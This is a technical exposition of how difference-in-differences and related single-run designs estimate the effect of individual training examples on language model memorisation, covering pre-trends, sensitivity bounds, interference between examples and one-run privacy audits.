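In economics, anticipation usually means that people respond to a policy before it starts, for instance after an announcement. A language model cannot respond to a batch before training on it. The no-anticipation assumption therefore holds exactly for the effect of a single example, provided the step at which the model trained on it is recorded correctly.

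The no-anticipation assumption can fail when the question is about a text instead of one training example. A publisher may want to know how a model would score an article if it had never trained on the article in any form. Suppose the model trains on a near-duplicate at step 10,500 and on the article itself at step 40,500. For the publisher's question, the treatment began 30,000 steps before its recorded start, and the baseline checkpoint at step 40,000 already contains part of the effect.

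Fenaroli gives a formula for the consequences. Let $\varphi$ be the effect already present at the baseline, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the groups' untreated trends from the baseline to the later checkpoint. Then

$$\text{effect} = \text{DiD} + \varphi - \delta$$

If the near-duplicate had raised the article's score by 10 points at step 40,000 and trends were otherwise parallel, a DiD estimate of 25 would correspond to a total effect of 35. The estimate of 25 would still correctly measure what the second copy added. The formula also assumes that the training data contains no copies of the held-out texts, a problem discussed in the next section.

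Deduplication reduces anticipation but doesn't rule it out. The method used to deduplicate Pythia's training data detects documents with a large overlap, so a quotation or licence inside otherwise different documents can remain duplicated. Long documents cause a milder form of the same problem, because training sequences from other parts of a book may teach the model the book's characters and style before it trains on a given page.

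Second passes over the data are a clearer case. Lesci and colleagues explain that the extra half pass in Pythia's training contains the same documents as the first pass but not necessarily the same sequences, because the documents are cut in different places. A search for an exact sequence from step 110,000 might find no earlier match, even though the model has already trained on all of its text, perhaps in pieces at two unrelated steps. The baseline for that sequence includes whatever the model retained from the first pass, so DiD estimates the additional effect of training on the text again. Repetition also affects older cohorts. If a cohort from step 20,000 seems to gain at step 120,000, the model may have trained again on some of that cohort's text.

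One remedy is to move the baseline to a checkpoint before the text first appeared, so that the estimate measures the total effect of all its appearances. Parallel trends must then hold for longer. In the publisher's example, the interval grows by 30 checkpoints, and a drift of 4 points per checkpoint between the groups would add a bias of 120 points to an effect of perhaps 35. Another remedy is to search the training data and drop every example with an earlier near-copy. The estimate then excludes repeated texts, which may be the ones a publisher cares about most.

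### Checking trends before training

Before step $g$ the model has trained on neither the cohort nor the held-out set, so a researcher can check whether the two were moving in parallel up to then. For each checkpoint $t$ before the cohort's treatment, the difference in trends since the previous checkpoint $t-1$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_t = \big(\bar{Y}_t(g) - \bar{Y}_{t-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_t(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{t-1}(\infty)\big)$$

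Economists call these differences pre-trends. If the groups were moving in parallel, each pre-trend should be zero apart from noise. Lesci and colleagues collected the scores needed to check this. The cohort at step 95,000 has 94 pre-trends, the cohort at step 2,000 has one, and the first cohort has none because its baseline is the untrained model.

Such checks are common in economics and often weak. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, simulated what would happen in 12 published papers if the treated and comparison groups had been drifting apart at a steady rate. In the worst case, a drift that the usual test would miss half the time caused a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time. Roth explains the problem using a case with one period before treatment, one after, equal standard errors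 and no true effect. A steady drift shifts the estimates before and after treatment by the same amount, so if the check misses the drift half the time, the estimate after treatment will be falsely significant half the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

The earlier worked example, with 100 trained and 2,000 held-out texts, had a standard error of 9.7 points. With a standard error that large, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect a 4-point drift between two checkpoints only about 7 per cent of the time. The drift would have to be around 19 points, not far below the estimated effect of 25, to be detected half the time.

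Researchers studying Pythia could score more of the million or so sequences in each cohort, whereas economists studying US states cannot add more states. If the spread and correlation of the scores stayed the same, scoring 10,000 of these sequences and 20,000 held-out texts would cut the standard error to about 1.2 and raise the chance of detecting the same drift to about 93 per cent. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart also makes a steady drift easier to detect, because the drift accumulates over the interval.

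Estimates that pass a test for pre-trends can also be more biased than estimates in general. Suppose the training texts' scores are rising relative to those of the held-out texts. If the sampled training texts happen to score low at the baseline, the recent rise is hidden and the test is less likely to detect it. The same low baseline makes the change after training look larger. In Roth's simulations, keeping only the estimates that passed sometimes more than doubled the bias in the first period after treatment.

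In *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026) propose a procedure that allows for this selection. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable pre-trend violation, then tests whether the actual violation is below that limit. If the test passes, the researcher reports a confidence interval that is wider than usual, because it allows for a violation after treatment as severe as the one before it and for the uncertainty in measuring that earlier violation. If the test fails, the researcher does not report an effect estimate. The intervals keep their stated coverage among the studies that pass, at least in large samples. When Mikhaeil and Harshaw reanalysed a local government reform in Vietnam, two of three outcomes passed. The theory covers a treatment that starts at the same time for every treated unit, so it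 fits a single cohort better than a whole memorisation profile.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw also discuss two other approaches. Equivalence tests require the researcher to show that the drift is negligible, instead of merely failing to find one. And Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille showed in 2026 that, if the assumptions hold exactly, ordinary confidence intervals remain valid after a broad class of pre-tests, though they may be wider than necessary. For models with a truly random split, checking the pre-trends therefore does no harm and may reveal a mistake in the records.

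Parallel pre-trends do not guarantee parallel trends after treatment. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that when past outcomes influence later ones, pre-trends can be exactly parallel even though the trends after treatment are not. A pre-trend test cannot detect this at any sample size. Such a test would also miss the problem with the late mathematics stage, because the groups start to diverge only when treatment begins. In that case, knowing how the developers ordered the data is a better safeguard than any number of earlier checkpoints.

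### How much drift would overturn an estimate

Instead of deciding whether trends are parallel, a researcher can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed the most widely used version of this idea. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap in untreated trends that has built up between the baseline and checkpoint $t$. The change in $\delta_t$ from one checkpoint to the next is the drift. Their relative-magnitudes bound limits every drift after treatment to a multiple $\bar{M}$ of the largest drift before it:

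$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar{M} \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

Checkpoint 0 is the baseline here. Setting $\bar{M} = 0$ imposes exact parallel trends. Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar{M} = 1$ as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before treatment as after.

Take the worked example's estimate of 25 and suppose that the largest drift between neighbouring checkpoints before training was 4. Ignoring sampling error, the first effect after training lies between

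$$25 - 4\bar{M} \quad \text{and} \quad 25 + 4\bar{M}$$

With $\bar{M} = 1$ the range is 21 to 29, and with $\bar{M} = 2$ it is 17 to 33. The lower end reaches zero at $\bar{M} = 25/4 = 6.25$, which is called the breakdown value. The effect is positive as long as the drift after training was less than 6.25 times the largest drift seen before training.

Estimates of persistent effects are much more fragile because drift can add up across checkpoints. Fenaroli shows that the margin at the $h$-th checkpoint after the baseline is $h$ times as wide as at the first. If the estimated effect has shrunk to 12 by the fifth checkpoint, the range is 12 ± 20$\bar{M}$ and the breakdown value is only 0.6, so a drift smaller than one already seen could account for the whole estimate.

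A breakdown value of 6.25 would be very high for an applied study, but the calculation leaves out sampling error. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, defines the breakdown value as the point where the 95 per cent confidence interval first includes zero. That value is 0.30 for the number of comments per day and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. Sampling error also affects the benchmark. With a standard error of 9.7, the largest of 50 pre-trends would typically be about 24 even if the true drift were always zero. A researcher would need much bigger samples to learn that the largest drift was 4. Rambachan and Roth provide confidence intervals that account for noise in both the pre-trends and the estimate, and their software package, *HonestDiD*, computes them.

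The largest earlier drift may also be a poor benchmark for a language model, whose scores change most at the start of training. For a late cohort, a large drift from the first few thousand steps would make the bounds needlessly wide. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method by giving earlier periods different weights, so a researcher could give more weight to checkpoints close to the treatment. The researcher should fix the weights in advance, since otherwise they could easily choose ones that favour the desired result.

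If the gap between two collections has been growing steadily, it may make more sense to use Rambachan and Roth's smoothness bound instead, which limits how much the drift can change from one interval to the next. Suppose the training texts gained 4 points on the held-out texts in the interval before training. If the drift continues unchanged, it accounts for 4 of the estimated 25 points and leaves an effect of 21. If the drift can change by up to 3 points, the effect lies between 18 and 24. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes an estimator that gives a single number by assuming the drift stays the same, but recommends bounds when the earlier data do not fit a straight line.

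All these calculations treat the pre-trend as drift, but it could also come from anticipation. If copies of the cohort's texts appeared shortly before the recorded step, the cohort would also gain relative to the held-out set. Correcting for a continuing drift of 4 lowers the estimate from 25 to 21, while correcting for an anticipation effect of 4 raises it to 29. Pre-trends cannot distinguish drift from anticipation, so Fenaroli derives bounds that allow for both. With a single pre-trend of 4 and an assumed anticipation effect $a$ at the baseline, the remaining drift is $4 - a$ and the effect lies within $25 + a \pm \bar{M}\,|4 - a|$.

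| Anticipation effect at baseline | Drift before training | Range with $\bar{M} = 1$ | Range with $\bar{M} = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 21 to 29 | 17 to 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 to 29 | 23 to 31 |
| 4 | 0 | 29 | 29 |

Economists often have to guess how much people anticipated a policy. When training data is public, a researcher can search the batches just before the treatment step for copies of the cohort's texts, then recompute the pre-trend without the examples that have copies there. If copies explain the whole pre-trend, there is no sign of drift and the range shrinks to a single value.

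## Interference between training examples

The proof behind the DiD estimator also assumes that training on one example does not change the score of another. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. König and colleagues write it for $n$ units as

$$Y_i(a_1, \dots, a_n) = Y_i(a_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the model trains on text $j$ and 0 if it does not. On the left side, the score of text $i$ can depend on whether the model trains on each of the texts, while on the right side it can depend only on whether the model trains on text $i$. In the minimum wage study, interference would have occurred if New Jersey's higher wage had drawn workers across the border and changed employment in Pennsylvania.

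Taken literally, the assumption is false for a language model. The model scores every text with the same parameters, so an update from one batch changes the scores of all other texts. Without this interference, training would not improve the model on held-out texts.

### Own effects and spillovers

Consider a cohort and a held-out set with $n$ texts between them, and suppose for now that the effects of training on different texts simply add up. The score of text $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is then

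$$Y_i = b_i + A_i \tau_i + \sum_{j \neq i} A_j s_{ij}$$

The indicator $A_i$ is 1 if the model trained on text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the score text $i$ would have if the model had trained on none of the $n$ texts. The own effect $\tau_i$ is the change that training on text $i$ causes in its own score. The spillover $s_{ij}$ is the change that training on text $j$ causes in the score of text $i$.

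If a separate coin toss decides whether the model trains on each text, the result for text $i$ doesn't change the chance that any other text is in the training data. Trained and held-out texts therefore receive the same spillovers on average, so subtracting the held-out mean from the trained mean leaves only the average own effect.

Developers usually fix the size of the training set instead of tossing coins. If they choose $m$ of the $n$ texts at random, a trained text receives spillovers from $m - 1$ others and a held-out text receives them from $m$. With $\bar{\tau}$ for the average own effect and $\bar{s}$ for the average spillover between two texts, the expected difference is

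$$\bar{\tau} - \bar{s}$$

The extra term appears because leaving out one text makes room for another, but it is tiny in practice. In the earlier worked example, the held-out texts improved by 35 points while the model trained on the cohort. If that cohort had contained 1,024,000 sequences, as in Pythia, the average spillover from one sequence to another would be about 0.00003 points, compared with an estimated own effect of 25 points. The trained texts' total improvement of 60 points is the sum of this own effect and 35 points of spillovers.

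The argument also works if effects are not additive. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that use a model's scores to guess whether a text was in its training data. It defines the potential outcome $Y_i(a)$ as the score that text $i$ would have if its own assignment were set to $a$ and all other assignments kept their actual values.

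The coin toss for text $i$ is independent of the other tosses, so the text's expected score is $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)]$ if it is trained on and $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(0)]$ if it is held out. The difference is the effect of the text's own inclusion, averaged over all possible outcomes of the other tosses. In contrast, $\tau_{g,c}$ holds the rest of the run fixed. The two are close if the effect of a text's own inclusion depends little on which other texts the model trained on.

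### When spillovers do not cancel

If related texts tend to end up in the same group, trained and held-out texts no longer receive equal spillovers. The estimate is then biased by the average total spillover on trained texts minus that on held-out texts. This violates parallel trends, because spillovers from other texts would affect a text's score even if the model had not trained on it. Checking earlier checkpoints may not reveal the problem, since the unequal spillovers may not begin until the model trains on the cohort.

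Long documents are a likely source of this bias. Suppose a book fills 20 sequences, and training on one of them raises the score of each of the others by 0.5 points more than it raises the score of an unrelated text. If developers hold out some books entirely and train on all 20 sequences of each other book in the cohort, each trained sequence gains an extra 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 points from the rest of its book. With an own effect of 25 points, the DiD estimate is 34.5.

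Shuffling sequences across the run reduces the bias in instantaneous effects. With 95 cohorts, on average only 0.2 of the other 19 sequences fall into the same cohort, which adds 0.1 points. But for a cohort near the start of the run, almost all the other sequences come later, and by the final checkpoint they could add close to 9.5 points, minus whatever the model has forgotten. Residual effects of early cohorts are therefore more vulnerable to this bias than instantaneous effects. This applies to the Pythia experiment, because Lesci and colleagues drew their held-out sequences from documents that the Pile's creators had set aside whole.

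Near-copies can bias the estimate in the other direction. If 4 per cent of held-out texts have a near-copy in the cohort, and training on the copy raises those texts' scores by 25 points, the held-out mean rises by 1 point and the estimate falls from 25 to 24. With a random split of the original collection, trained texts would have near-copies in the training data just as often. Deduplicating only the training data, as in the Pythia experiment, can upset that balance. Unless someone also compared the two sets, held-out texts may have more near-copies in the training data than trained texts do, which would make the estimates too low.

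Developers can avoid most of these problems by splitting the sequences at random after deduplication and cutting. Other parts of the same book would then appear in training as often for held-out sequences as for trained ones. This works for estimating the effect of one sequence, but it would be a poor way to measure how a model performs on unfamiliar books.

### One example or the whole batch

An own effect describes what would have happened if the model had trained on everything except one text. Removing a whole cohort would have a different effect. The table uses the worked example, in which trained texts rose from −5,210 to −5,150, and assumes that the texts in the cohort have no special connection to each other.

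| Imagined change to the run | Trained text's score without the change | Score with the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out this text only | −5,150 | −5,175 | 25 |
| Replace the cohort with similar texts | −5,150 | −5,175 | 25 |
| Skip the cohort altogether | −5,150 | −5,210 | 60 |

Skipping the cohort also removes the 35 points of general improvement that came from it. Replacing the cohort with new texts keeps that improvement, because they provide similar spillovers. The batch replacements in *Train Once, Answer All*, described earlier, are this kind of comparison.

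When the texts in a cohort are related, leaving out one text has a different effect from replacing the whole cohort. Suppose the training data contain two copies of a poem. The poem's score is −75 with both copies, and would be −80 with one and −100 with neither. Leaving out one copy lowers the score by 5 points, so each copy has an own effect of 5. Removing both lowers it by 25, while the two own effects add up to only 10.

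A publisher who asks what a model learned from an archive of 10,000 articles usually wants to know the effect of the whole archive. DiD on individual articles can miss most of this effect if the articles repeat each other. A researcher could instead train on some whole archives and hold out others, but would then need many archives to get a precise estimate.

### Does random assignment solve the problem?

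König and colleagues call interference between training examples a central threat to single-run designs and write that it "received little discussion in the literature". DiD does not remove this threat, because its parallel trends assumption replaces only the assumption that the trained and held-out groups are comparable.

Even et al. are more optimistic. They liken a single training run with randomly included examples to a randomised trial in which participants affect each other, such as a vaccine trial with herd immunity. Random assignment still gives the estimate a clear meaning, as the derivation above showed. However, it does not guarantee that the estimate from one run is close to the true average, because all the scores come from the same model and are not independent. For example, one unusual batch that damages the model can shift thousands of scores at once.

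Their solution is to limit how much the model can depend on any one text. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1 - Ce^{-t}$, for some constant $C$, the error of the difference estimator is

$$|\hat{\tau} - \tau| = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{t}{n}} + \sqrt{nt\alpha^2} + \sqrt{nt\beta^2}\right)$$

The $O$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. A larger $t$ gives more confidence and a wider bound. The three terms cover different sources of error:

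- **Sampling error, $\sqrt{t/n}$.** This is the usual error from scoring a limited number of texts. It would be there even without interference, and it shrinks as the number of randomly assigned texts $n$ grows.
- **Interference on held-out texts, $\sqrt{nt\alpha^2}$.** The number $\alpha$ limits how much replacing one training text can change the model's expected loss on a new text.
- **Interference on trained texts, $\sqrt{nt\beta^2}$.** The number $\beta$ limits how much replacing one training text can change the loss on any other training text.

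The interference terms grow with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$ because the influences of randomly chosen texts partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the estimate to converge on the true effect.

With 10,000 randomly assigned texts, and with $t$ and the constant factor set to 1, the sampling term is 0.01. If $\alpha$ is one divided by the roughly 97 million sequences in a pass through Pythia's data, the held-out interference term is about 0.000001. But if $\beta$ is 0.001, the interference term for trained texts is 0.1, ten times the sampling term.

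#### How well the conditions fit language models

The condition on $\alpha$ is the more plausible of the two. Even and colleagues note that for regularised convex problems such as ridge regression, $\alpha$ is of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of training examples. Earlier theory gives nearly the same rate for neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, if the loss is smooth, its slope is bounded and training stops early. Large language models go through most of their data only once, which should help. But their developers typically use variants of the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, and the smoothness conditions are hard to check for a model with billions of parameters.

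The condition on $\beta$ is harder to defend. It holds exactly for a model that fits every training example perfectly, because replacing one example leaves the loss on all the others at zero, and it holds approximately for a model that nearly does. Large networks trained for many passes over a small dataset may fit it that closely, but language models trained in a single pass do not. In Pythia, training on a sequence raised the average log-likelihood per token by at most about 0.1, and the losses stayed far above zero. For such models, the condition would have to follow from some other kind of stability, which has not been proved.

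Near-copies also cause difficulty because $\beta$ has to cover the worst possible pair of texts. Replacing one copy of the poem above changes the other's score by 5 points, even if almost no other pair in the dataset interacts as strongly. A few such pairs can make the theoretical bound useless while hardly affecting the actual average.

The bound is also conservative because the proof limits the errors of the trained and held-out means separately and then adds them. If an unusual batch lowers all scores by the same amount, the estimate does not change, but the bound includes the shift for both groups. A large bound therefore does not mean that the estimate is wrong.

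The theorem concerns the simple difference between groups, but its reasoning should extend to DiD under random assignment. The baseline checkpoint comes before any training on the cohort, so its scores are the same however the texts are later assigned. Subtracting them shifts each text's score by a fixed amount and doesn't change how sensitive the score is to other training texts. The result also covers scores that fall outside 0 to 1, such as log-likelihoods, if their range is finite and the error is rescaled to match.

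Even and colleagues also prove that, if training is stable enough, the average effect on the loss approaches zero when the number of randomly assigned texts is much larger than the number of model parameters. This fits the intuition that a small model can't store much about each text. However, the result does not explain why the smallest Pythia model shows no persistent effects, because the number of sequences, 97 million, is not much larger than the model's 70 million parameters.

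#### One run compared with many

Even and colleagues tested the theory by comparing a single run with 400 separate runs, using linear regression on artificial data with about 2,000 training examples per run. Each separate run contributed one example, which they added to the training data in half of the runs. The single-run estimate used 2,000 trained and 2,000 held-out examples. They repeated the comparison 100 times for two training methods, using ridge regression with 2,500 input variables and a privacy-preserving version of gradient descent with 400 variables.

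The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trained example looks more like training data than a randomly chosen held-out one. A value of 0.5 means the scores distinguish trained examples from held-out ones no better than chance.

| Training method | Many runs | One run |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.561 ± 0.016 | 0.561 ± 0.019 |
| Private gradient descent | 0.504 ± 0.018 | 0.503 ± 0.017 |

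The agreement is very close, but it is weak evidence about language models. Even and colleagues chose both methods because they satisfy the stability conditions, so the experiment confirms the theorem in a setting where it should hold. There was almost no effect to estimate with private gradient descent. Their experiments on neural networks, including Pythia, tested a correction for differences between the trained and held-out groups, and did not compare one run with many runs.

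If the held-out set is properly randomised, interference mainly changes what an estimate means. Any remaining error is probably small unless a few texts strongly influence many others. The warning from König and colleagues matters most when a developer assigns related texts to the same group, or when a researcher presents the average own effect as the effect of a whole dataset.

### Measured interactions between training data

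*Train Once, Answer All* offers a direct way to measure spillovers between datasets. The goal was to run several experiments in one training run, which is valid only if the experiments do not affect each other's outcomes. The paper defines experiments as independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are present.

To look for violations before a full run, the researchers took a checkpoint of a small OLMo 2 model at step 100,000 and trained it for another 100 steps with one dataset mixed in. They then measured the outcomes associated with all the datasets. They repeated this for each dataset to get a matrix with direct effects on the diagonal and spillovers elsewhere.

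The first experiment applied the test to ten standard benchmarks, adding the correct answers for one benchmark at a time to the training data. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are two sets of school science questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, although the added text made up only about 0.15 per cent of the training tokens. Many other pairs also affected each other, and training on all ten benchmarks at once raised scores by more, on average, than training on each separately.

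Spillovers this large would badly distort a DiD study with the wrong comparison group. Suppose that training on ARC-Easy raised accuracy on that benchmark by 20 points, and a researcher used ARC-Challenge as the held-out set. Even if the two benchmarks would otherwise have changed equally, the 6.2-point spillover to ARC-Challenge would reduce the estimate to 20 − 6.2 = 13.8 points.

The researchers then tested nine of their ten planned experiments for interference, on subjects as different as invented facts, mathematical puzzles and hidden triggers. Each experiment's data replaced about 1 per cent of the training tokens, and no experiment's data had a statistically significant effect on another's outcome. The results were similar at a checkpoint from much later in training and in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Together with the benchmark results, this suggests that strong spillovers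 occur mainly between closely related data.

The test has limited power to rule out weaker spillovers. The researchers counted a change as significant only if it fell outside an interval based on how much the same score fluctuated over 2,000 steps of ordinary training. For the larger models, accuracy on the mathematical puzzles moved by around 1 percentage point without any intervention, so a smaller spillover would have gone unnoticed. A run of 100 steps also can't show interactions that take much longer to develop.

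The remaining experiment, on texts that the model completes word for word without having trained on them, shows another limit of the method. The experiment requires certain texts to be absent from the whole training run, but the checkpoint had already seen them. The researchers note that what a model memorises may depend on its training data in ways that a brief test cannot reproduce, and give the privacy onion effect as an example.

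### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that leaving out some training examples can change how much a model memorises others. Unusual examples are the easiest for an attacker to identify as training data. When the researchers removed these examples and retrained the model, other examples that had seemed safe became vulnerable.

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, researchers removed the 5,000 most vulnerable training examples and then examined the ten remaining ones whose vulnerability had risen most, excluding any with duplicates in the training set. On these ten, the attack's average advantage over guessing rose from 0.42 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect success. These figures describe an extreme case, because the researchers selected the ten for their large increases. The paper also reports that the effect is local, since a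 few outliers were enough to mask each of these examples, and randomly chosen examples did not change in the same way. For some examples on which the attack initially had an advantage of less than 0.02, targeted removals raised it to as much as 0.22.

Such interactions change a text's own effect, much as a second copy of the poem reduces what the first one contributes. A simple spillover would instead add the same amount to the text's score whether or not the model trains on it. Removing a few neighbours may hardly change the average effect over a cohort, even if it almost doubles the effect for one text.

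### Limits of privacy auditing in one run

Privacy researchers face a related problem when they check whether a training method protects individual examples. A method is differentially private at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one example cannot make any output more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely. In a one-run audit, researchers randomly choose which of many test examples to include, train once, and try to guess from the result which ones they included. Accurate guesses put a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

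*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proved that such audits often cannot find the true value, even with the best possible test examples and guesses. An audit can fall short because the method leaks only a few examples, leaks badly only on rare occasions, or mixes its inputs so thoroughly that an auditor can't separate their effects. Keinan and colleagues call this last problem "interference" and consider it the key barrier. They adapted the term from *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), which argues that a one-run audit needs many independent sources of randomness in the method being tested.

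The XOR function is a clear example of interference. Each input is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Someone who knows the output and all but one of the inputs can work out the missing one, so the function provides no privacy. But if all the inputs are random and unknown, the output reveals nothing about any one of them, so an auditor's guesses are right only half the time.

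An average effect of zero does not prove that no text matters. Suppose adding a text to a model's training set raises the model's score by 1 if the number of other texts in the set is even and lowers it by 1 if that number is odd. If texts are assigned at random, the average effect is zero, although adding any text always changes the score. Real training is unlikely to behave like this.

Keinan and colleagues also simulated audits of DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, at a privacy level of $\varepsilon = 2$. When each test example affected a separate model parameter, which removes interference between examples, the audits gave an average lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of only 0.49. With eight examples per parameter, the bound rose to 0.62 because the auditor had more chances to make confident guesses. Interference therefore cannot explain the whole gap between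 these bounds and the true value. A later paper, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), reports that audits can reach the true level for the algorithms it targets, but identifies dependence between examples as the main technical difficulty.

One remedy Keinan and colleagues propose is to tell the auditor, after each guess, whether the example was included. The auditor can then allow for that example's influence when guessing about the others. In simulations of a single training step, this version of the audit kept improving as they added more examples per parameter, while the ordinary audit got worse beyond about five.

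Researchers who use DiD on a model with public training data can do something similar, because they know every assignment from the start. They could split the held-out texts by whether the cohort contains a near-copy or another part of the same document. Comparing how much the two groups' scores changed while the model trained on the cohort would estimate the spillovers from related texts. This comparison needs its own parallel trends assumption, because the groups may differ in other ways, since texts with near-copies are often boilerplate.

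## Other comparisons within one training run

The parallel trends assumption is hard to defend when developers chose the held-out texts differently from the training texts. Researchers may still find a fair comparison in the same run by inserting texts at random before training begins, comparing items just inside and just outside an arbitrary cutoff, or reweighting the held-out texts to resemble the trained ones. König and colleagues call studies that make comparisons within one run single-run designs. None of these designs avoids interference, because the same parameters produce all the scores.

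### Inserting texts at random

Researchers who can change the training data before a run starts can let chance decide which texts go in. If $Y(k)$ is the score that a text would have after the model trained on $k$ copies of it, the average effect of $k$ copies is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(k) - Y(0)]$$

Researchers estimate this effect by subtracting the mean score of the texts left out from the mean score of the texts inserted $k$ times. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so they need no assumption about trends. But they have to plan the study before training, and the result applies only to the kind of text they chose to insert.

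*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses this design for the one-run privacy audits mentioned in the previous section. Earlier audits trained a model hundreds of times with and without a particular example. This audit needs only one run because a separate coin toss decides whether to include each of many examples. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring examples were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and doesn't have to guess about the rest.

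If a training method has privacy level $\varepsilon$, each guess is right with a probability of at most $e^\varepsilon / (1 + e^\varepsilon)$, leaving aside a small correction for methods that allow rare failures. With $r$ guesses, the auditor can reject a claimed $\varepsilon$ at 95 per cent confidence if the number of correct guesses reaches

$$\frac{r e^\varepsilon}{1 + e^\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, r \ln 20}$$

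Suppose 800 of 1,000 guesses are right. The square root is about 38.7, so the auditor can reject every value of $\varepsilon$ up to about 1.16, and the true value is probably higher.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier whose training method guaranteed an $\varepsilon$ of at most 4, and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. An $\varepsilon$ of 1.8 allows guesses to be right up to 86 per cent of the time, and an $\varepsilon$ of 4 up to 98 per cent. The gap may be due to the audit rather than an overly pessimistic guarantee. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* notes that this kind of audit underestimates the true $\varepsilon$ even for the Gaussian mechanism, a basic method that adds normally distributed noise to a result.

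An audit and a DiD study can use the same data for different purposes. When the auditor sees only the final model, Steinke and colleagues score each example by how much its loss fell between the untrained model and the final one. The mean score of the included examples minus that of the excluded ones is a DiD estimate with the untrained model as its baseline. The audit can produce a high bound without a large average effect if the auditor can tell with confidence whether some of the examples were included. Auditors often insert artificial examples that are easy to detect.

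### Random insertion in language models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues built a suite of language models to study memorisation through random insertion. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each has a standard version and a perturbed version, for which the researchers inserted book passages, biographies, benchmark questions and other texts between ordinary documents. They randomly assigned most of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. The copies came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set. Before inserting them, the researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched the chosen texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

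The table shows how well loss separated inserted passages from passages left out in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The passages came from unpopular books. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.539 means the group averages differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. A researcher would need about 400 texts in each group for the estimated difference to be twice its standard error. After 16 copies, the difference is almost 0.9 standard deviations, and about a dozen texts in each group would be enough.

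The effect of a copy also depends on the rest of the run. Wei and colleagues found that, on nearly all tasks, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. To check whether the copyright, privacy and benchmark texts interfered with one another, they trained three more models, each with only one of these sets. The results matched those of the model trained on all three.

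*Train Once, Answer All* describes ten experiments that shared one training run of 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight graphics processors. Together, the experiments changed 1.8 per cent of the training tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and reproduced their main findings.

One of these five added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the training data. The researchers left out 10,000 questions and inserted 8,000 questions four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times. Four repetitions raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points.

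The first of these effects is uncertain. With accuracy near 55 per cent, the difference in accuracy between 8,000 inserted and 10,000 held-out questions would have a standard error of about 0.75 points. In a related test, the researchers inserted questions only early in the run and measured the effect at the end. The effect was significant for four repetitions but not for the intermediate numbers of repetitions. They suspect this was because the groups of questions differed to begin with.

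Both projects have a baseline model that could correct for such imbalances. Let $\bar{Y}_k$ be the mean score of texts inserted $k$ times in the experimental model, and let $\bar{B}_k$ be the mean score of the same texts in the baseline model, which trained on none of them. The corrected estimate is

$$(\bar{Y}_k - \bar{Y}_0) - (\bar{B}_k - \bar{B}_0)$$

This is DiD with a second model in place of an earlier checkpoint. If one group of questions is 1 point easier for both models, that difference cancels. An earlier checkpoint is less useful when insertions are spread over the whole run, because the only checkpoint from before all of them is close to the untrained model. The disadvantage is having to train a second model, unless a suitable one already exists. *Train Once, Answer All* avoided most of this extra training by using the existing OLMo 2 model described earlier.

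A baseline model can also reveal effects that DiD would miss. In another experiment, synthetic mathematics problems made up 0.09 per cent of the training data. The experimental model solved 51.5 per cent of new five-step problems, and the baseline model solved 5.8 per cent. Training on some problems had taught the model to solve others. A DiD study with held-out problems as its comparison group would subtract this improvement as part of the general trend.

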